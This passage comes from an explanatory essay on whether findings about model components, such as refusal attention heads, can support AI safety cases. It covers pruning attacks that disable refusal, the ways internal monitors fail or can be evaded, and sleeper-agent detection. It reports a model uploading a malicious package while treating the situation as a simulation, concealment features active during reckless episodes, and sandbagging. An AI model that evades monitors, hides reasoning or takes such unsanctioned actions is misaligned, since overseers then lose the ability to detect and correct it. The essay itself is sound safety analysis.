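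The training recipe therefore partly determines how concentrated refusal is. Flattening one head breaks refusal in Llama-2-7b-chat partly because of how Meta trained that model in 2023, and a different recipe applied to the same base model might have given a different result. Differences in training could also explain why removing groups of heads has very different effects in Phi-4-mini and Gemma-2-2B.

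A list of important components can therefore go out of date when a developer retrains the model. NeuronGuard shows this happening within a single training run. The pruning attack succeeded 4 per cent of the time when Gao and colleagues updated the list of neurons every 200 steps, 10 per cent when they updated it every 400 steps, and 26 per cent when they updated it every 800 steps. NeuronGuard is designed to push refusal away from the listed neurons, so a list may go out of date more slowly under ordinary fine-tuning.

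*Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) examines what happens when later training relies on a fixed list of components. It found that gradient-based methods for locating components can identify in advance some of those that will be critical after the update, so the changes are partly predictable. Some findings may also stay accurate for longer than others. Llama 2's safety heads seem to owe most of their role to pre-training, so a record of where a model detects the subject of a request could still be accurate after a record of what its refusals depend on is out of date.

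Developers can check this with each new version by comparing the effect of removing the components on the old list with the effect of removing those on a new list. The search takes little time. Xie and colleagues scored a model's neurons on 1,000 examples in less than two minutes.

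## What evidence would let a safety claim rest on a component?

Suppose a developer finds an attention head that matters for refusal and wants to cite it as a reason to release a model. The developer could be making any of four claims, and could easily present evidence for a weak one as if it supported a strong one.

| Claim | What it needs | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Local: the head affects refusal here | Removing or patching it changes refusals on new prompts of the same kind, more than for matched heads | The effect disappears on new prompts, or matched heads have the same effect |
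| General: it does so in other settings | The same result in settings drawn from the whole range that the claim covers | Too many settings in that range where the head makes no difference |
| Monitoring: watching the head will reveal unsafe behaviour | Known rates of missed cases and false alarms, on new inputs and against people trying to evade the monitor | Unsafe behaviour while the head's activity looks normal |
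| Safety: the system is safe because the head works | An argument that every serious route to harm depends on the head or meets another safeguard | Serious harm while the head does exactly what it should |

The claims grow stronger down the table, but evidence for one doesn't automatically count towards the next. Zheng and colleagues' detector showed that a head can be useful for monitoring without producing refusals. A head that is essential for refusal can also make a poor monitor, so no number of removal experiments can establish the monitoring claim.

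### Scoring the local and general claims

Barez and colleagues propose five dimensions for judging a finding about a model's internals. Attribution faithfulness is whether a component's importance score matches what happens when researchers intervene on it. Completeness is how much of the behaviour the component accounts for, and stability is whether the finding survives a new random seed or reworded prompts. Causal validity is whether the component is necessary, sufficient and specific. Human interpretability is whether the explanation helps people predict or repair the model.

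Necessity is the share of the behaviour that disappears without the component:

$$\text{Necessity} = 1 - \frac{\text{average of } M \text{ without the component}}{\text{average of } M \text{ in the intact model}}$$

If $M$ is the refusal rate, Frank's group of ten heads in Phi-4-mini scores 0.76 and the gate alone scores 0.03. Specificity is the size of the effect on the target behaviour divided by the total size of the effects on that behaviour and a set of control behaviours. For example, if removing a head lowered refusal by 0.40 and lowered scores for resisting flattery, arithmetic and translation by 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02, its specificity would be 0.40/0.50, or 0.8. The score depends on which controls the researchers include, and a short list of easy controls will inflate any head's score.

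An average necessity score doesn't show how widely an effect holds across inputs, which matters for the general claim. A score of 0.5 could come from a head whose removal halves the chance of refusal on each request, or from one whose removal ends half of the refusals and leaves the rest unchanged. Barez and colleagues separate these cases with behavioural coverage, the share of inputs on which the effect exceeds a chosen minimum. If the intact model always refuses and the minimum is 0.3, coverage is 100% for the first head and 50% for the second.

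Their test for rewording compares the variation in an effect $s$ across paraphrases with its overall size:

$$\text{Consistency} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}(s)}{\mathbb{E}[s^2]}$$

If removing a head lowers refusal by 0.4 on three wordings of a request and has no effect on a fourth, the mean effect is 0.3, the variance is 0.03 and the mean square is 0.12, so the consistency is 0.75. A tiny effect that never varied would have a consistency of 1, so consistency is hard to interpret without the size of the effect.

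Human interpretability may be the hardest test for a safety head to pass. Researchers would tell some people what the head supposedly does, ask them to predict the model's answers to new requests, and compare their accuracy with that of people given no explanation. A vague explanation like "it detects harm" probably wouldn't help people much in predicting answers to borderline requests.

Most of these scores concern the local claim. Rewording a prompt is a smaller change than switching the language, the behaviour or the model, and Barez and colleagues list poor performance under these larger shifts among the field's open problems. They also acknowledge that any pass mark is somewhat arbitrary and that measuring all five dimensions takes substantial resources. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) proposes grading interpretation methods in tiers of evidence, because isolated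 successes are a poor reason to trust a method.

### How little four successes prove

Suppose researchers try a set of heads in $k$ randomly chosen settings and it works in all of them. If the true failure rate is $f$, the chance of this result is $(1-f)^k$. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of $f$ at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

$$(1-f)^k = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad f = 1 - 0.05^{1/k}$$

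| Settings tried, all successful | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 4 | 53% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

After succeeding in four out of four settings, the heads could still fail in about half of all settings. Lowering that upper bound to 5 per cent takes 59 settings if there are no failures, or 93 if there is one.

A setting here means a kind of prompt, a behaviour or a model. A thousand prompts from one dataset give a precise result for that dataset, but they count as one setting. Merrill and Srivastava's deception heads were tested in four new games, so even if the games had been chosen at random, the results would not have ruled out a failure rate as high as 53 per cent.

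The researchers designed the games rather than drawing them at random, and hand-picked settings support even weaker conclusions. If a head works in every English setting and no others, and half of all settings are in English, it will succeed in four randomly drawn settings only one time in 16. It will always succeed in four English settings picked by a researcher, but those results provide no evidence about the other half. The formula also assumes that the draws are independent, so several datasets from the same collection provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones.

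Selective reporting has the same effect. Barez and colleagues complain that published work often shows carefully selected examples and leaves out failures. If a team tries eight settings and reports only the four that worked, readers will calculate a bound of 53 per cent, when the full results would give 81 per cent.

Nobody has a complete list of the settings in which a model will be used, so developers can't sample from one. A developer could instead write an approximate list by combining kinds of harm with languages and formats, then sample from it at random. The bound would then apply only to the settings on that list.

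Even a good bound describes an average, and attackers don't choose their settings at random. If a safeguard fails in 5 per cent of settings, someone who tries 20 at random has a 64 per cent chance of finding a failure, and someone who learns from each attempt will usually do better.

### Watching a head

A monitor can be accurate and still produce mostly false alarms. Suppose that it flags 99 per cent of unsafe conversations and 1 per cent of safe ones, and that one conversation in 10,000 is unsafe (these figures are invented). Out of a million conversations, it flags 99 of the 100 unsafe ones and about 10,000 safe ones, so about one flag in a hundred is correct. That may be good enough if a quick second check follows, but it may be useless if every flag means shutting down a customer's account.

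The case for internal monitoring is that it can catch what behavioural tests miss. Barez and colleagues cite experiments on "sleeper agents", models that researchers trained to hide a harmful behaviour during ordinary testing. In 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues showed that the models' activations could be used to detect the behaviour. This was a favourable case, since the researchers knew what behaviour had been trained into the models.

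Recent incidents outside the laboratory provide some support for measuring what a model represents as true independently of its written reasoning. Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, even though its written reasoning repeatedly called the situation a simulation. There were plain signs that the internet connection was real, and the model acted as it might have if it had known this. A monitor that read only the written reasoning could have been misled.

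*Reckless Agentic Behavior*, by hugobowne, summarises an Anthropic analysis of an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, in which features associated with concealment and strategic manipulation were active during reckless episodes. This suggests the features could be useful for monitoring, but Anthropic had already identified those episodes as reckless. To turn the features into a monitor, Anthropic would also need to know how often they are active when nothing is wrong.

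Researchers disagree about how reliable such monitors can become. Neel Nanda, who leads a mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, used to think that interpretability was a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards. *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (Nanda, 2025) explains why he changed his mind. When a reader pointed to a deception detector with a reported accuracy of 95 to 99 per cent, Nanda replied that he would be shocked if probes gave more than 99 per cent confidence on unfamiliar inputs in new generations of models, though he thought they might in a well-studied domain with a well-studied model.

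Barez and colleagues point out that internal tools such as monitors can also fail silently, because a feature that no longer tracks its concept raises no error. They recommend checking these tools continuously on live data and combining them with behavioural safeguards. If developers train a model against its monitor, the model may learn to encode the same information in parts of the network that the monitor doesn't cover.

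### Can a part make a system safe?

Engineers routinely certify parts. A comment on *Systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe*, an online post about AI safety, gives the example of a metal rod in a car, which is just as strong whether or not a safety standard for it exists but would be unwise to use without one. A developer might similarly hope to certify a safety head and rely on it.

Certifying a safety head differs from certifying a rod in a car. A car designer knows what load the rod has to bear, and the rod's strength doesn't depend on the rest of the car. Nobody has written a specification for a safety head, and retraining other layers can change the head's effect even if its own weights stay the same.

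Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, raise a problem that would remain even if the safety head worked perfectly. Suppose a criminal asks a model for an email reminding someone of a project deadline and asking them to open an attachment. The request is harmless as written, and the malicious part is the attachment, which the model never receives. The head would not flag the request, and the phishing attack would go ahead. To prevent this, the model would have to refuse to write emails. Narayanan and Kapoor would instead rely mainly on email scanners and lists of blocked web addresses.

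This example refutes an unqualified version of the safety claim, but its scope is limited. Narayanan and Kapoor mainly discuss misuse, and think their argument applies less strongly to accidents and to inputs that trick a model. They also name exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful however they are used. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to their essay, argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it. The two positions are compatible. A head that helps a model refuse to produce intrinsically harmful material is useful, but it gives us no evidence about phishing.

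The engineer Nancy Leveson argues that accidents can happen even when every part of a system works as intended. In a hypothetical AI case, a program splits a harmful project into 12 innocent-looking tasks and gives each one to a separate copy of a model. The project succeeds even though the safety head works in all 12 copies. A part can also fail without making the system dangerous. Snover, in *AI Safety Is a Category Error*, describes a system that can output only "HotDog" or "Not HotDog". It would be hard to do much damage with it, whatever its heads compute.

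A model can also produce the same behaviour through another pathway. This redundancy is often useful for refusal, because other components may keep the model refusing if one head fails, but it also makes deception harder to remove. Barez and colleagues describe a hypothetical report which concludes that a deception circuit is gone, when removing it has caused a backup pathway to emerge.

None of this makes partial evidence worthless. Nanda sees interpretability as one layer among several, which helps most if its errors are unrelated to those of the other layers. Suppose a behavioural test and an internal monitor each miss a share $m$ of dangerous cases, and their misses have a correlation of $\rho$. Both miss the same case with probability

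$$m^2 + \rho\, m(1-m)$$

If two checks each miss 10 per cent of cases, together they miss 1 per cent when their errors are unrelated, 5.5 per cent when the correlation is 0.5, and the full 10 per cent when they always miss the same cases. A safety head's usefulness therefore depends less on its accuracy than on whether it catches cases that other checks miss. A monitor trained on the same list of harmful requests as the behavioural tests may well miss the same cases they do.

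### Looking for deception and finding none

Developers may also base a safety claim on the absence of a bad component rather than the presence of a good one. Barez and colleagues imagine a safety team that has just fine-tuned a model. The team picks 1,000 features that seem relevant to malicious behaviour, finds that none contributes to deception, and concludes that the model is safer. But features with harmless-looking descriptions can also contribute to deception, and the team didn't examine them.

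A search that finds nothing is still evidence, and its strength depends on how likely the search was to succeed. Let $\pi$ be the probability, before the search, that the model contains a deception circuit, and let $d$ be the chance that the search would find it. If the search never raises a false alarm, the probability after finding nothing is

$$\frac{\pi(1-d)}{\pi(1-d) + (1-\pi)}$$

In another hypothetical case from Barez and colleagues, an analysis covers 30 per cent of a model's computations. If the circuit exists and is equally likely to be anywhere, the analysis has a 30 per cent chance of finding it ($d = 0.3$). Suppose the initial probability that the circuit exists is 10 per cent. Finding nothing lowers that probability only to 7.2 per cent, whereas finding nothing in a search with $d = 0.99$ would lower it to about 0.1 per cent. In practice, researchers don't know $d$, and it will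 be lower than the coverage suggests if training has pushed the circuit into parts of the model that they don't analyse.

Barez and colleagues want reports to state how much of the model they examined. A team could write that it found no deception circuit among the connections with the top 10 per cent of attribution scores. That claim is much narrower than saying that no such circuit exists. If the team used a sparse autoencoder, it could also miss a mechanism that is present in the model but absent from the autoencoder's reconstruction of the model's activity.

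Full coverage wouldn't be enough either. Three research teams studied small networks trained on group operations, a kind of abstract arithmetic. The first proposed an explanation in 2023, the second argued in 2024 that it was incomplete and offered another, and the third found in 2025 that both were incomplete. These networks were tiny and their task had an exact mathematical description, so explanations of deception in a large model deserve less confidence than these explanations did.

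Nanda makes the same objection to using interpretability to rule out deception, and asks whether understanding 90, 99 or even 99.99 per cent of a model would be enough. More broadly, he argues that people correctly see that a deceptive model could fake its outward behaviour, but then assume that looking inside it has no equally deep problems. He doubts that either approach will be highly reliable for systems much more intelligent than people, and tentatively defines "highly reliable" as a 99.9 per cent chance of stopping a catastrophe. He also says he can't predict what large numbers of advanced AI systems doing interpretability research might achieve.

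Some replies to Nanda's essay defend a larger role for internal evidence. One reader suggested running only the part of the model that researchers understand. If they understood 99.9 per cent, they could leave out the rest, along with any deception hidden in it. Another agreed in principle but knew of no explanation that covered more than 20 to 50 per cent of even the small part of a model it described. A further reply warned that a reconstruction can carry over information nobody has understood, so a working copy wouldn't prove that researchers understood it.

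Another reader argued that some dangers can't be detected without internal evidence, because a safe model and a dangerous one could give identical answers in every test. The reader conceded that two models that behaved identically on every possible input would be equally safe. But no test covers every input, so the argument still applies to inputs the model will receive in use that developers didn't test. It shows that internal evidence may be necessary, but not that the internal evidence now available is good enough.

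A more modest proposal was to measure only whether deception is high and rising or low and falling from one model to the next. This wouldn't require an inventory of every circuit, but the measure would have to keep the same relationship to deception as the models change, so the proposal depends on the claim that findings generalise across models.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, is more hopeful. He argues that developers can currently discover jailbreaks only in practice, but that looking inside models might let them block all jailbreaks systematically. That would be a much stronger result than any component finding so far. It would need an account of every route to a harmful answer, and a single safety head is at most part of one route.

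### What laboratories rely on in 2026

Developers increasingly set out their reasoning in documents that resemble safety cases. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Because the argument is about a system in a context, a fact about an attention head can only support a larger step in it.

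Anthropic's documents give internal evidence a supporting role of this kind. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) bases its argument about sabotage partly on prior expectations, drawn from sources such as experience with earlier models and the incentives created by training, and partly on an assessment of the current model's alignment. Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 lists "exploratory" interpretability investigations among the evidence that the model could not have undermined the alignment assessment, alongside the model's limited reliability at complex tasks, tests of whether it recognises evaluations, and exercises with deliberately misaligned models. The internal evidence helps to judge whether the behavioural tests can be trusted, which is easier than showing directly that the model is safe.

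Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on Claude Mythos Preview, adds evidence from monitoring the training process and from measuring relevant capabilities, such as keeping secrets and reasoning in ways that observers can't read. This evidence concerns the whole model or its training.

According to Zvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic's August 2026 report defines misalignment as a property of a particular computation in a particular context. This property need not be observable from outside, and the definition mentions interpretability tools that may not exist yet. Under this definition, good behaviour can't prove that a model is aligned, so internal evidence could become more important. Finding that individual components are harmless wouldn't prove it either, because the same attention head can take part in an acceptable computation in one context and a misaligned one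 in another.

*Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a reader's analysis of the August report, summarises part of the report's reasoning as "absence of evidence is evidence of absence". Whether that is reasonable depends on $d$, the chance that the company's checks would have found covert misalignment. The analysis notes that deliberate underperformance is inherently hard to detect, which suggests that $d$ is low for that danger.

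Tests can miss a whole type of failure. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described failures that its pre-deployment evaluations had missed and that appeared during limited internal use of a model built for long tasks. The company paused access, built new evaluations and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions. Testing a safety head on single requests would also have missed these failures, because they arose from the model's persistence over many steps.

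### Testing one imagined head

A hypothetical 8-billion-parameter chat model gives harmful answers to 2 per cent of a list of harmful requests. When researchers replace one attention head's output with its average output, the figure rises to 42 per cent. This is good initial evidence for the local claim. The table lists tests they could run to see how far the result generalises. They should choose the head, the method of removing it, the scoring and the pass marks before they begin. The pass marks given here are only illustrations.

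| Test | What the researchers do | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out prompts | Remove the head on requests from several unrelated sources, including new kinds of harm and new languages | The rise is under 20 points in any source |
| Matched controls | Remove 100 other heads from the same part of the network, one at a time, and repeat everything on harmless requests | More than five of them do as much damage, or answers to harmless requests get clearly worse |
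| Other behaviours | Measure giving in to a mistaken user, deceptive actions and an ordinary choice unrelated to safety | The ordinary choice changes about as much as refusal does |
| Retrained model | Remove the same head after a further round of training | The rise is under 20 points |
| Unrelated models | Repeat the search, with the same rules, in models drawn at random from a list | The search finds no head that passes the first two tests |
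| Another modality | Present the same requests as pictures and as speech | Removing the head leaves refusals of these requests unchanged |
| Adversarial pressure | Ask people who know about the head to get harmful answers while its activity looks normal | They succeed more often than a limit agreed in advance |

A failed test usually narrows the claim without destroying it. If the head matters for written requests but not for pictures, the developer can still rely on it for a text-only product. Failing the matched controls is more serious because it undermines the local claim and makes the later tests pointless, so researchers should run that comparison early.

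The test on other behaviours can count against two claims. If removing the head damages an ordinary choice as much as it damages refusal, the head isn't specific to refusal. If removing it doesn't affect flattery or deception, the head may still be a good refusal head, but the developer shouldn't call it a general safety mechanism.

In unrelated models, the researchers have to look for a head with the same function, since head numbers don't correspond across models. They should also count each model as one setting. Success in four out of four models would still leave a 95 per cent upper confidence bound of 53 per cent on the failure rate, and that bound holds only if the models were a random sample. For requests made in pictures or speech, they first need to confirm that the intact model refuses, because removing the head can't reduce refusals if there are none.

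The adversarial test provides the most direct evidence about the monitoring claim. If 299 independent attempts all fail, the 95 per cent upper bound on the success rate is 1 per cent, but only for similar attempts by similarly skilled people. A single success refutes a claim that nobody can evade the monitor. Harmful answers given while the head works normally also count against the safety claim, unless another safeguard catches them.

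Nanda's *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025) describes his team's move towards testing interpretability on measurable tasks connected to concrete safety goals, and gives an example from Anthropic's work in which simple steering did better than more complex methods. If the developer wants to use the imagined head as a monitor, it is also worth comparing it with the obvious alternative, a second language model that reads the conversation. If the second model catches the same cases at lower cost, the developer has little reason to monitor the head.

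Barez and colleagues warn that attackers could use a detailed account of a safety mechanism to write requests that avoid it, and advise researchers to work with developers on fixes before releasing such details. They also defend openness, because other teams need access to a finding to replicate it or discover where it fails. A developer could give independent evaluators the full details of a safety head and publish the test results without identifying the head.
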